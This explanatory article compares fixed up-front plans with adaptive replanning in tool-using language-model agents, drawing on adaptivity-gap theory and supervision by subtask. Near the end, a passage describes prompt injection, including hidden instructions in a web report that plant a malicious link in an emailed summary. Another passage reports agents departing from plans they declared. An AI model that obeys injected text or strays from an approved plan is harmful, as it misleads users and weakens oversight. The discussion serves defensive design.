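# Adaptive replanning versus fixed up-front decomposition in tool-using agents

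## Agents, task trees and supervision by subtask

Adaptive replanning and fixed up-front decomposition are two ways for an AI agent to divide a long task into subtasks. With fixed up-front decomposition, the agent writes all its subtasks before its first action and does not change them afterwards. With adaptive replanning, it rewrites the subtasks it has not yet done based on what it has observed. The choice affects how often the agent succeeds and how well a person can supervise it, since a supervisor can read and correct a written list of subtasks before any work begins.

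### The agent loop

A tool-using agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a database, reads the result, and decides what to call next. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma et al., 2026) divides each turn of this loop into smaller operations. The agent retrieves whatever in its memory is relevant to the current observation and reasons about it. It then plans one or more actions toward its goal, picks one, and runs it through a tool. Finally, it stores the result in memory and starts the next turn from there.

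*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses the term "harness" for the ordinary software around the model, including the control loop, the protected space where tools run, the memory and the rules for retrying after an error. A plan can be stored in the text the model reads or in the harness. If it is only in the text, the model can drift away from it at any turn. If the harness stores it as a list and gives the model one item at a time, program code enforces the order.

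Chen and colleagues define a task as a desired end state and a criterion for checking that the agent has reached it. A subtask is a part of a task with its own end state and criterion, so that someone can state it, carry it out and judge it separately. The planner writes the subtasks, and the executor carries them out with tools. One model can fill both roles under different instructions, as it does in most of the experiments on four agent benchmarks in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026).

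When subtasks have subtasks of their own, the plan forms a task tree. The whole task is the root, its subtasks are the branches, and the subtasks that the executor carries out directly are the leaves. Oota and colleagues count a plan as a tree only if the results of the lower subtasks contribute to the subtask above them, which excludes a flat list with phase headings. In their tree-building agent, the planner labels each subtask either as a single action, which goes straight to an executor, or as a bundle that a lower-level planner must split again. Another model call then condenses the results of the lower subtasks into one or two sentences for the level above.

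### An example: the duplicate invoices

Suppose some of a company's customers receive the same invoice twice, and the company asks an agent to find and fix the cause. The order service records each sale and announces it, the billing service creates an invoice for each announcement, and the mail service sends the invoice to the customer. A fault in any of the three could produce the duplicates.

An agent that fixes its plan in advance has to guess where the fault lies or else plan work on all three services. If it guesses billing, its plan might look like this:

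1. Search the billing database for orders that have two invoices.
2. Find the code in the billing service that creates invoices.
3. Add a check that refuses a second invoice for the same order.
4. Run the billing service's tests.
5. Release the change and watch for new duplicates.

The written plan is good. Each step is concrete, and an engineer who knows the system could approve it in a minute. It also solves the problem if the fault is in the billing service.

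An agent that builds its tree as it goes starts with less. It writes two branches, "find the cause" and "repair the cause", and puts a single leaf under the first: compare the two copies that one customer received. Both copies turn out to carry the same invoice number. The billing service gives every invoice it creates a new number, so it created only one, and suspicion moves to the mail service. The agent adds a leaf for reading that service's log, where it finds one request from billing and two attempts to send. The outside mail provider had accepted the first message but confirmed it late, and the mail service tried again. Only at this point can the agent fill in the second branch:

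- Stop the duplicate invoices
  - Find the cause
    - Compare the two copies of one invoice
    - Read the mail service's log for that invoice
  - Repair the cause
    - Attach an identifier to each message, so that the provider discards a repeat
    - Test the change with a confirmation that arrives late
    - Check whether the other known duplicates follow the same pattern

If the two invoice numbers had differed, the new subtasks would have covered the billing and order services instead. No sensible first draft of the tree could have included the test with a late confirmation, because nobody knew yet that confirmations mattered.

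### A scale from fixed plans to no written plan

According to Qi and colleagues, decomposition methods differ mainly in when they split the task relative to execution. They separate "proactive" methods, which plan before any action, from "progressive" ones, which alternate between planning and acting. These two labels are a little coarse, since their own comparison lists LLM-Planner, a system for agents in physical or simulated surroundings, and LLMCompiler, which arranges calls to tools, as proactive yet able to replan. A finer scale would measure how much of the task tree is written before the first action and how the tree may change afterwards.

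| Approach | Written before the first action | What changes during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | Every subtask | Nothing |
| Revised plan | A complete draft | Any subtask not yet done |
| Split only after failure | The task alone | A subtask that failed gets subtasks of its own |
| No written plan | The task alone | The agent chooses one action at a time |

Oota and colleagues define a fixed plan as one in which the agent commits to a complete, ordered sequence of steps. The agent may look at the result of each step only to carry out the current one, and a failure does not change the number or order of the steps that follow. However, they instruct the executor to treat the subtask as a hint and ignore it if it does not match what the task needs. Only the list of steps is fixed, so a supervisor who has approved the list has not approved each tool call.

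An agent that revises its plan also drafts its subtasks at the start, but after each one a replanner decides whether to continue, change the remaining subtasks or stop. In the invoice example, such an agent could begin with the five billing steps and replace the last four once the evidence pointed to the mail service. Other agents, such as ADaPT (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023), split a task only after failure. They first give the whole task to the executor and call the planner only for what the executor could not complete.

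Agents with no separate plan are at the far end of the scale. Their standard design comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At step *t*, the agent has a context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) containing all observations *o* and actions *a* so far, and a policy π(aₜ | cₜ) selects the next action. *ReAct* adds free-text "thoughts" to the set of possible actions. A thought has no effect on the outside world and brings back no observation, but it joins the context, where it can influence later steps. A thought may well contain a plan, but the loop doesn't store that plan separately, and the next thought may drop it. A person can read the thoughts as they appear and even edit one to redirect the agent, but has no list of steps to approve beforehand.

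The scale describes when an agent plans but not the shape of its plan. An agent can write a deep tree in full before it acts, or extend a flat list one item at a time. Oota and colleagues treat the tree as a separate planning mode, alongside the fixed list and the revised list. They add a fourth mode in which the agent tries several competing plans and keeps the best result.

### Why supervisors want subtasks

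Someone who supervises the invoice repair as a single task can only check whether the duplicates have stopped, and by then the agent has already changed live software. Subtasks let the supervisor check smaller things earlier, such as whether the two copies really carry the same number and whether the proposed change to the mail service matches its description. The supervisor can also grant permission for each subtask separately, letting the agent read logs freely but leaving the release of new code to a human. If the repair fails, the record of subtasks narrows down where it went wrong. Subtasks thus contribute to what may be called overseeability, the degree to which a supervisor, human or machine, can tell what an agent will do, is doing or has done, and can still change it.

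In AI safety, an influential source for the idea is *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), which proposed iterated amplification as a way to train models on tasks too hard for a person to judge as a whole. A human expert splits a hard question into easier subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the expert combines the answers. The model then learns to predict these combined answers, which makes it a better assistant for the next round. For example, few people could directly judge which of two public transit designs is better, but they could compare the designs on usefulness, cost and risks, and split cost further into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. The experiments covered only five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path in a graph, and a hand-written algorithm did the splitting in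 place of a human. The model learned these problems from between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to that algorithm, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples. The experiments did not test whether people can split messy real tasks in this way. The method also discards the tree of subquestions after training, and the finished model may solve the problem quite differently.

Iterated amplification did not require anyone to fix the tree in advance. In the shortest-path problem, the first subquestion is about the next point on the route and the second is about the distance from that point, so the second question depends on the first answer. This caused no difficulty for supervision because the expert, or the algorithm that replaced the expert, produced every question. In a tool-using agent, the planner is a model, and the supervisor reads a split that the model made.

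In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) proposed training a model to split tasks into subtasks small enough for a judge of human-level ability to assess. They also showed how a plan can go wrong even when a supervisor approves every subtask. In their example, an agent books a restaurant for a group. Asking each guest for preferences, finding a restaurant that suits everyone and reserving a table are all harmless subtasks. But an agent could use the same three subtasks to reserve a table at every restaurant anyone mentioned and only then look for one that suits everyone, which would create many needless bookings. A supervisor therefore has to review the order of the subtasks and the connections between them as well as the subtasks themselves, because replanning changes that order and those connections.

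Recent evidence on judging by subtask is mixed. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected human judgements on 3,957 questions relevant to AI oversight. In one condition, a model divided each question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the human rater. Groups of three raters reached 64.5% accuracy this way, against 62.5% without help. But on the questions that the model alone had answered wrongly, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, and on detailed plans that were unsafe, it fell from 89.7% to 84.9%. The comparison is observational, so the subtasks may not be the whole cause. One likely contributor to the lower accuracy is that raters often started from the model's own answers. On a set of questions about cultural knowledge, the model had filled in 96% of the subtasks.

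### Replanning before language models

Changing a plan mid-run is much older than language models. Around 1970, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute controlled a wheeled robot with a planning program called STRIPS. STRIPS described each action by the conditions it required and the facts it would add to or remove from the robot's model of the world, and searched for a sequence of actions that would achieve the goal. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes a second program, PLANEX, which supervised the execution. For every point in the plan, PLANEX computed the minimum set of facts that the remaining steps relied on. After each action, it compared these sets with the current model, starting from the end of the plan, and resumed at the latest point whose facts all held. The robot could therefore skip a step that had become unnecessary or repeat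 one that had failed. If no set held, PLANEX called STRIPS for a new plan.

Fikes traced the procedure through a task in which the robot must push three boxes together. The robot discovers that two boxes are already side by side, so PLANEX drops the step that would have joined them. Then a door listed as open in the model turns out to be closed. No part of the original plan applies any more, so STRIPS plans a detour through two other doors to fetch the third box. The robot then returns to the original plan for the final push.

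Replanning was a last resort in this design because it took so much computing time. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) observed that many execution problems would disappear if the system made a whole new plan after every step, but rejected the idea as "too costly". In *Hierarchical Robot Planning and Execution System*, Nilsson (1973) described a program that mixed planning with execution at several levels of a hierarchy, an early design similar to the task tree that grows during the run.

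For decades, most research on replanning treated it as a matter of saving computation. Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014), in *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, drew attention to the work that a changed plan creates. Someone has to compare the new plan with the old one and check that it can still be carried out, and the agent may have to explain the changes to others, including human supervisors. A language model can draft a new plan in seconds, which removes much of the computational objection to replanning, but the time a supervisor needs to read the plan has not fallen in the same way.

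In the invoice example, suppose a supervisor has approved the five billing steps. The agent carries out the first and finds no order with two invoices in the billing database, which is good evidence that the other four steps concern the wrong service. If the agent continues anyway, it follows the approved plan, but customers keep receiving duplicate invoices. If it turns to the mail service, it has a much better chance of fixing the fault, but it will be changing software that the approved plan never mentioned. The supervisor can ask to see the new plan first, although what the agent finds in the mail service's log may soon make that plan obsolete too. Until the cause is known, the agent will keep making observations that improve its plan and make the reviewed version out of date.

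## Why some tasks cannot be fully planned in advance

An agent that writes its whole plan before acting has to choose every subtask without the information its early steps would provide. Decision theory offers a way to calculate how much value the agent loses as a result. It loses nothing if it would do the same thing whatever it found, but for some tasks it loses most of the value it could have achieved.

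### The value of looking first

Suppose an agent must pick one plan *a* from several, and could make an observation *o* before choosing. Let P(o) be the probability of each observation, and U(a, o) the expected value of plan *a* in the cases where the agent would observe *o*. An agent that commits in advance earns the value of the plan with the best average:

F = maxₐ Σₒ P(o) U(a, o)

An agent that looks first can pick the best plan for each observation, so it earns the average of the best values:

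R = Σₒ P(o) maxₐ U(a, o)

The formulas differ only in the order of the maximum and the sum, but R is never smaller than F. The best plan in the first formula is still available after every observation, so an agent that observes first can always follow it and earn F. It earns more if some possible observation would make a different plan better. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, credits the best-known proof to a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good, and found a version of the idea in two unpublished pages that the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

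This assumes that looking has no downside. If looking reduces the value of the outcome by *c*, the agent should look only when *c* is less than R − F.

The proof also assumes that looking leaves the situation unchanged. Skyrms gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello must keep a match dry and lights it to make sure, which uses it up. Similarly, an agent that tests for duplicate invoices by sending a real order through the live system might bill another customer twice. The proof also requires the agent to draw the right conclusion from what it sees and choose the best plan. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes cases where free information harms even an agent that reasons perfectly. For example, someone who learns who the villain is before choosing a crime novel will enjoy the novel less. Such cases have little bearing on software repair, where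 knowing the fault does not make the repair less valuable.

### The invoice repair in numbers

In the duplicate-invoice example, suppose the probability that the fault lies in the billing service is 0.5, in the mail service 0.3 and in the order service 0.2. Fixing the fault has a value of 10. Each attempted repair subtracts 3 from that value, whether or not it works, and a diagnosis that identifies the faulty service subtracts 1.

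| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Repair billing only | 0.5 × 10 − 3 | 2 |
| Repair billing and mail | 0.8 × 10 − 6 | 2 |
| Repair all three | 10 − 9 | 1 |
| Repair in order, stop on success | 10 − (3 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 3) | 4.9 |
| Diagnose, then repair one service | 10 − 1 − 3 | 6 |

The best fixed list of repairs is worth only 2. Most of the improvement over that list comes from checking after each repair whether the duplicates have stopped. The agent still goes through the services in the same order, but half the time it makes only one repair, and it becomes worthwhile to keep the order service on the list as a last resort. Diagnosing first is better still, because the agent then makes only repairs that help.

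The value of the diagnosis depends on what else the agent can observe. With a free diagnosis, the agent would earn 7, which is 5 more than with the best fixed list. But an agent that can check its own repairs already earns 4.9 without a diagnosis, so the diagnosis is worth at most 2.1 to it. If a diagnosis cost 3, the same as a repair, the agent would do better to repair the billing service first and check whether that worked.

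### Plans with branches

A task can depend heavily on observations and still allow full review in advance. In the calculation above, the agent could plan at the start to diagnose the fault and list one repair for each of the three possible results, so it would not need to write a new plan during the run. This is a contingent plan, which has a branch for each foreseen observation. It also earns 6 because it leads to the same actions as diagnosing first and planning the repair afterwards, and a supervisor can review all three branches before the agent starts.

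Contingent plans don't work when nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance. In the invoice example, the agent could have planned a branch for the mail service, but without knowing about the late confirmations it could hardly have written more than "find out what is wrong and fix it". A supervisor who approved that branch would not know what steps they were approving, because the agent would still have to plan them later.

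The other obstacle is the number of branches. Suppose a task has four points where the agent could see any of ten outcomes, and each outcome requires a different continuation. A complete contingent plan would have 10⁴ = 10,000 branches. At one minute per branch, a supervisor would need about 167 hours to read it, and the run would follow only one branch. An agent that replans writes only the continuation it needs after each of the four observations. This gives the supervisor much less to read, but the supervisor can't read it before the run.

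### How much a fixed plan can lose

The invoice numbers come from a single invented case. To find out how much a fixed plan can lose in general, researchers look for the worst case across a whole class of problems. Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008) introduced the usual measure, the adaptivity gap, in *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem*.

In the stochastic knapsack problem, each item has a known value and an uncertain size, and its size becomes known only when it goes into the knapsack. The first item that doesn't fit earns nothing and ends the process. The same mathematics covers jobs of uncertain length that must finish before a deadline, which is closer to an agent working through subtasks with a limited budget. A non-adaptive policy is a fixed order of items, while an adaptive policy chooses each item after seeing how much room is left. If ADAPT(I) and NONADAPT(I) are the expected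 values of the best policy of each kind on an instance I, the adaptivity gap is

sup ADAPT(I) / NONADAPT(I), taken over all instances I,

or in words, the largest ratio that any instance can reach or approach. The ratio is never below 1, because a fixed order is simply an adaptive policy that ignores the remaining room.

One of their examples, rescaled to a deadline of one hour, has three jobs of equal value. Job 1 takes 12 or 36 minutes with equal probability, job 2 always takes 48, and job 3 takes 24 or 54 with equal probability. The best fixed order is 1, 2, 3, which completes two jobs if job 1 takes 12 minutes and one if it takes 36, for an average of 1.5. An adaptive policy also starts with job 1, but if that job takes 36 minutes, it switches to job 3, which has an even chance of fitting into the remaining 24 minutes, and this raises the average to 1.75.

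Dean and colleagues proved that the gap is at most 4, improving on the bound of 7 in their 2004 version. This means that for any number of jobs with independent lengths, some fixed order earns at least a quarter of what the best adaptive policy earns. Their proof uses a benchmark calculated from the jobs' values and average lengths. No adaptive policy can earn more than twice the benchmark, and a simple fixed order earns at least half of it. That order puts the jobs with the most value per unit of expected time first, unless one job is so valuable that the policy should attempt it alone. The true gap may well be smaller than 4. The worst instance in the 2008 paper had a ratio close to 1.25, and Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, have since found instances with a ratio of about 1.37.

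The number of branches in a policy's decision tree can be a poor measure of how hard the policy is to describe. In one instance from the same work, with *n* items of two types, the best policy's tree has at least as many leaves as there are ways to choose half of the *n* items, which is 184,756 for 20 items. Yet the policy simply uses one type when the remaining capacity is odd and the other when it is even, as long as both are available. A supervisor could easily review this rule, even though the tree is too large for anyone to review.

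For problems closer to diagnosis, *Non-Adaptive Evaluation of k-of-n Functions* (Nielsen, Rohwedder and Schewior, 2025) gives exact limits on how much more effort a fixed order of checks can require than an adaptive one. The task is to find out whether at least *k* of *n* checks pass, with as little effort as possible. Suppose an agent needs to know whether a majority of 21 equally demanding checks pass. Ten are practically certain to pass, ten are practically certain to fail, and one is equally likely to do either, but the agent has to run a check before it can count the result. An adaptive agent runs the uncertain check first and then the ten that will complete the majority, so it runs 11 checks. An agent with a fixed order has to guess in advance which ten to run after the uncertain one. Half the time it guesses wrong and has to run the other ten as well, so it runs 16 checks on average.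 When all checks take the same effort, the ratio of fixed-order to adaptive effort can approach 1.5 but never exceed it. When they take different amounts, the tight upper bound on the ratio is 2.

For other problems, no constant bounds the gap between adaptive and fixed plans. In stochastic probing, an agent chooses which of *n* uncertain elements to inspect and which to keep, under rules about the permitted combinations. *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First* (Rubinstein and Singla, 2026) showed that under very general rules the gap can grow roughly with the square of the logarithm of *n*. The hard instances are tree-shaped, and the agent may inspect only the elements along one path and those branching directly off it. An adaptive agent uses each result to decide which way to go, while a fixed plan must choose the whole path before seeing any results. This resembles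 an investigation in which each finding determines what is worth looking at next.

### How far a few observations go

An agent can also take a middle course between a fixed plan and full adaptivity by checking results only occasionally. Barak and Talgam-Cohen studied this case and cited language models as a motivation, since every prompt and the tool calls it triggers take time and money. They focused on a harsher version of the knapsack problem, in which exceeding the capacity forfeits everything collected so far, as when a drone's battery runs out before it can bring its samples home.

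In this version, a single look at the remaining capacity can multiply the expected value by up to 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69. Full adaptivity can achieve at least twice the expected value of a fixed plan, so on some instances an agent with one look falls short of full adaptivity by a factor of at least 1.18 (2 divided by 1.69). The upper limits on the shortfall are looser. Barak and Talgam-Cohen proved that a fixed plan is always within a factor of 8.47 of full adaptivity, a plan with one look within 8.26, and a plan with a constant number of looks within about 6.44. Later proofs may lower these limits, so the small difference between 8.47 and 8.26 is weak evidence of how much one look helps.

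For jobs that are long on average, they also showed that an agent can follow the best adaptive policy for a limited number of steps, then switch to a fixed order, and lose almost nothing. The number of steps depends on the accuracy required, not the number of jobs. Rubinstein and Singla's related "Big-Decisions-First Principle" says that an agent should settle the highest-stakes decisions early and leave the small ones until later. Both results suggest concentrating observations on the largest uncertain parts of a task.

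Some problems need more than a few chances to replan. *Stochastic Submodular Cover with Limited Adaptivity* (2018) studies agents that must cover a target of size Q by choosing items whose contributions are uncertain. An agent that works in *r* rounds, and can change its plan only between them, may need about Q^(1/r) times as many items as a fully adaptive one. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, for a target of 10,000 the ratio is 10,000 with one round, 100 with two and 10 with four. Coming close to the performance of a fully adaptive agent requires a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of Q, and that many is enough.

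Finding a fault among many candidates can be just as demanding. *The Power of Adaptivity for Stochastic Submodular Cover* (2021) contains instances in which an agent must identify the true scenario among 2^(rℓ) possibilities. A fully adaptive agent needs about rℓ tests, but one limited to *r* rounds needs at least 2^ℓ/(4r)² tests. With r = 2 and ℓ = 20, the fully adaptive agent needs about 40 tests and the limited one needs more than 16,000.

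For some tasks, an agent can plan everything in advance except when to stop. In the Pandora's box problem, an agent pays to open boxes with uncertain contents and keeps the best prize. *Batched Pandora's Box* (Dughmi, Kalayci and colleagues, 2026) adapts the problem to cases such as sending several queries to a language model at once and keeping the best answer. The agent opens boxes in batches, pays a setup cost for each batch and sees all the results of a batch together. If it can open each box only once, a set of batches fixed in advance, with a rule for when to stop, earns at least half as much as the best adaptive policy. In a small example with three boxes, the fixed plan earns 2.232 and the adaptive policy 2.28. If the agent can draw from the same boxes repeatedly, as with repeated queries to one model, a fixed plan does as well as any adaptive policy, because the best policy is to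 repeat a single batch until the result is good enough.

### When costs make the gap unbounded

In the original knapsack problem, a job that overruns the deadline earns nothing, but the agent isn't charged for it. *Pandora's Knapsack via Simple Policies* (Barak, Berlin and colleagues, 2025) adds a price for each job, which the agent pays before learning how long the job will take. With this change, the loss from using a fixed plan can be arbitrarily large.

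In one of their instances, an agent has 100 jobs that are each worth 2 and cost 1.99, so each success earns 0.01. Every job has a 99% chance of being short and a 1% chance of being long. If the agent works in the right order, it can always finish its current job as long as all the earlier ones were short, but after one long job nothing else fits. An agent that may stop does so after the first long job and earns about 0.63 on average. An agent that can't stop goes on to the next planned job, overruns and loses 1.99, which wipes out the profit from 199 successes. It therefore does best to plan a single job and earn 0.01. Thinner profit margins can make the ratio between the two agents' earnings arbitrarily large.

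Barak and colleagues measured the danger with α, the largest ratio of a job's cost to its expected profit, which is 199 in this instance. They then compared agents that keep a fixed order but differ in what they may do during the run.

| What the agent may do with its fixed order | Worst-case loss against full adaptivity |
|---|---|
| Continue until the list ends or a job overruns | Grows in proportion to α |
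| Stop early | Grows in proportion to √α |
| Stop early, or skip a job when too little time remains | At most a constant factor |

The last row is encouraging for a supervisor because the agent can write down the job order and the minimum remaining time each job requires before it starts, using one line per job. This contingent plan has very simple branches and avoids the unbounded loss without replanning.

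### What carries over to agents

Subtasks that use paid services or change live software have costs that the agent can't recover, much like the jobs in Pandora's Knapsack. A plan for such subtasks should at least let the agent stop or skip steps. The fixed plans that Oota and colleagues tested allow neither. In the invoice example, the list that allows neither earns a third of what diagnosis earns, while the list with stopping earns more than four fifths. The result of comparing fixed and adaptive agents may therefore depend a good deal on whether the fixed agent is allowed to stop.

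The numerical bounds do not carry over because they assume that the planner knows the probability of every outcome, and a language model facing an unfamiliar system has only a rough idea of these probabilities. Barak and colleagues constructed an example in which this matters a great deal. It has "good" and "bad" jobs with the same value, cost and average length, but the good ones usually take no time and the bad ones usually take a little. After one bad job, every further job loses money on average. A planner that knows only the averages can't tell the two kinds apart, and if most jobs are bad, it earns almost nothing, however freely it replans.

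The theorems also assume a complete list of possible actions. Dean and colleagues noted that the adaptivity gap is meaningful only for problems where a fixed solution is possible, and that some problems are "inherently adaptive" because the agent must react to what it learns to reach a valid solution. Much of an agent's work is probably inherently adaptive, like the test with a late confirmation in the invoice repair.

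The adaptivity gap compares the best fixed plan with the best adaptive policy, and a language model may produce neither. Suppose the agent in the invoice example misreads the diagnosis with probability *q*, repairs the wrong service and stops there. Its expected value falls from 6 to 10(1 − q) − 4. At an error rate of 11%, it does no better than an agent that repairs the services in order and checks each time. At 40%, it does no better than the best fixed list. Observations are guaranteed to help a planner that uses them well, but only experiments can show how often a language model does so.

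## Agents that fix the plan before acting

Developers usually call agents with fixed up-front decomposition "plan-then-execute" agents. The planner can leave gaps for the executor to fill during the run, which lets later steps use the results of earlier ones. Without such gaps, the agent should do badly on tasks where later steps depend on those results. How much a supervisor learns from the plan depends on what goes into the gaps.

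### Writing the plan

The planner usually receives the task, a description of each available tool and sometimes a few example plans, but no tool results, because no tool has run yet. It may output a numbered list in plain English or a stricter format that ordinary code can read. For example, the guide *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a list in which each entry has one field for the step's description and another for the tool it requires.

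Later steps often need information that earlier steps have yet to find. *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) handles this with placeholders. Its planner labels each step's result, using #E1 for the first, and writes that label into any later step that needs the result. For example, to find a person's age, the planner might have step 1 search Wikipedia for the person and step 2 ask a language model to extract the age from #E1. After the tools have run, a final model call uses the plan and the results to write the answer.

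Kim, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*, used placeholders to build a dependency graph, which records what each step has to wait for. Suppose a user asks how much Microsoft's market value would have to rise to exceed Apple's. The planner writes two searches and a calculation that refers to both results. The searches don't refer to each other, so they can run at the same time, while the calculation waits for both. Ordinary code replaces the placeholders with the results and starts each step when its inputs are ready, without asking a model what to do next.

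### Carrying out the steps

Executors differ in how much they decide. According to Del Rosario and colleagues, the executor can be a simple loop that calls one function per step, or a ReAct agent that reasons through each step. *RunAgent* (2026) describes a design between the two, in which a model judges whether a step needs Python code or should be done directly by a language model.

Keeping all decisions out of the executor is hard. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, instructed their planner to write plans that require "ZERO judgment calls" from the executor. Each step must include the exact tool and arguments, and what to do if the call succeeds or fails. Yet they also instructed the executor to try another tool or argument when a call fails, and to work out any value that the plan doesn't supply.

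Jiang and colleagues also measured how much each role contributes by replacing the small model in that role with a larger one from the same family. On questions about financial documents, a larger executor raised accuracy by an average of 34 percentage points, while a larger planner lowered it by 6. On queries to medical records, the larger planner added 29 points and the larger executor only 3, probably because those tasks depend mostly on choosing the right query. The same strict instructions seem to have produced plans that specified most of the work in the medical tasks but left much of the financial work to the executor.

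An executor may also ignore the plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent under several versions of a standard plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. The plan was part of the agent's instructions, but nothing enforced it. With the standard plan, GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction phase, and DeepSeek-V3 often omitted phases or changed their order. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced these violations and helped the agents fix more bugs. A harness that enforced the order of the steps still couldn't ensure that the agent did each one properly.

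### When a step fails

If a step fails and the agent has no replanner, the executor can only retry the step or move on. The executor in *RunAgent* moves on once the current step succeeds or runs out of attempts. Later steps may then receive an error message instead of the data they need. Xu and colleagues tested an extreme case in which every tool returned "No evidence found". ReWOO's accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, fell from 42.4% to 13.2%, while a ReAct agent's fell to zero. ReWOO presumably did better because its final model call could still answer some questions from memory.

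An agent that acts on the physical world has no such fallback. *AEROS* (2026) reports a robotics test in which an alignment step failed 30% of the time. The fixed plan succeeded in 70 of 100 trials, about what one would expect if every misalignment ruined the task.

A step can also succeed without achieving its purpose. Xu and colleagues found plans that assumed a Wikipedia search would reveal a person's age. When it didn't, the next step still tried to extract the age from the results. *SIMMER* (2026) calls this kind of problem a latent failure, as opposed to an immediate failure, which blocks the next action. For example, a cook who forgets the baking powder can still mix and bake the cake, but it won't rise.

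The five-step billing plan for the duplicate invoices would fail in this way because none of its later steps depend on what the first search finds. A planner can guard against this by adding a step that checks whether the results so far still support the plan, but without a replanner or a prepared alternative, the agent can only stop if the check fails.

For some tasks, a planner can't produce even a reasonable first guess. Xu and colleagues give the example of a simulated household task, "put some vase in safe", in a room with more than 20 drawers, shelves and cabinets. The planner isn't given the vase's location, so a plan that is sure to work has to search every possible location.

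### Steps that leave the decision open

Instead of listing every possibility, the planner can write a vaguer step. A plan for the duplicate invoices might look like this:

1. Compare the two copies of one duplicate invoice. Store the result as #E1.
2. Use #E1 and the services' logs to identify the faulty service. Store its name as #E2.
3. Repair the faulty service, #E2.
4. Run the tests for #E2.
5. Release the change and watch for new duplicates.

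This plan remains valid whether the fault is in the billing, mail or order service. Every placeholder refers to an earlier result, and no step has to change during the run. A competent executor may even carry out the same repair as an agent that builds its task tree as it goes. But a supervisor who approves step 3 doesn't know which service the agent will change or how, because the plan leaves that decision to the executor, which makes it after the review.

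A supervisor can approve a step without knowing a placeholder's value if they would approve the step for every value the placeholder could take. For example, they can approve "Read the mail log for invoice #E1" because the step is just as acceptable for one invoice number as for another. They may need to know what #E2 is before approving "Repair #E2", because they might allow the agent to change the mail service but not the billing service.

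Automatic checks can miss gaps in a plan. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) presents a system whose planner tracks which kinds of information will be available at each step, but not the values. Suppose a user wants Monday's weather in Paris and Nice, and Tuesday's in Nice. The planner writes five actions: one city lookup, one date lookup and three forecasts. After the Paris lookup, it counts coordinates as available, though the agent has none for Nice. During the run, a language model adds the missing city lookup and a second date lookup, so the five planned actions become seven calls.

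Their software limits these additions. The model can insert up to four supporting actions at a time, but it can't add, remove or reorder the forecasts themselves. Every argument must also come from an identifiable source, such as the user's message or an earlier tool result, which makes the run easier to audit. The software can't determine whether an added call is necessary, so it would accept a pointless second lookup for Paris. It also checks whether a call concerned the right city only after the call. This is harmless for a weather forecast, but a mistaken change to live software would already have taken effect. In the invoice plan, the same kind of check would confirm that step 3 has the name of a service, but not that the service is at fault.

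### What a fixed plan offers

Fixed plans appeal to supervisors mainly because a single early review can cover the whole plan. A second model can do some of the reviewing. Jiang and colleagues tested a verifier that checked for missing steps, steps that couldn't run and wrong dependencies, and could return a plan for revision up to twice. On a benchmark of varied tool-use tasks, accuracy rose from 69.9% to 83.8% when GPT-5.4 checked plans by GLM-5.1, the weaker planner. When the models swapped roles, accuracy fell from 80.4% to 75.3%, so a reviewer that plans worse than the planner can evidently lower accuracy. The verifier also had no instructions to check for unwanted side effects, which a human supervisor would probably care about most.

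Fixed plans can also make costs lower and more predictable. A ReAct agent sends its instructions and all earlier results back to the model at every step, so the total text the model reads grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. ReWOO calls its planner once at the start and its final model once at the end. On HotpotQA, this cut the average from 9,795 tokens (word fragments) to 1,986. The saving depends on a simple executor, though. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, the executor was itself an agent and cost a median of 6.3 times as much as the planner. On one set of financial tasks, the planner wrote an average of 634 tokens and the executor read 239,071. A fixed list limits the number of planned steps, but costs remain unpredictable unless the harness also limits the work within each step.

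A dependency graph also saves time because independent steps can run in parallel. Kim and colleagues measured speedups over ReAct of 1.8 times on HotpotQA and 3.7 times on film recommendations, where the agent could research several films at once. Starting each step while the planner was still writing the rest gave a further speedup of up to 1.3 times, but it means the agent begins to act before anyone can review the full plan.

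The security argument concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document the agent will read. A ReAct agent chooses its next action after reading this text, so the hidden instructions can lead it to do something the user didn't intend. Del Rosario and colleagues explain that a plan-then-execute agent chooses its sequence of actions beforehand, so nothing it reads later can add a new one. This doesn't protect the data passed between steps. If the plan is to summarise a report from the web and email the summary to the chief executive, an attacker who controls the report can still put a malicious link in the email. Del Rosario and colleagues therefore recommend further safeguards, such as giving the executor only the tool the current step needs. The protection is also weaker when steps are vague. If the executor has to read logs to decide which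 service to repair, text in those logs can mislead it even though the list of steps stays the same.

### Plan review at a particle accelerator

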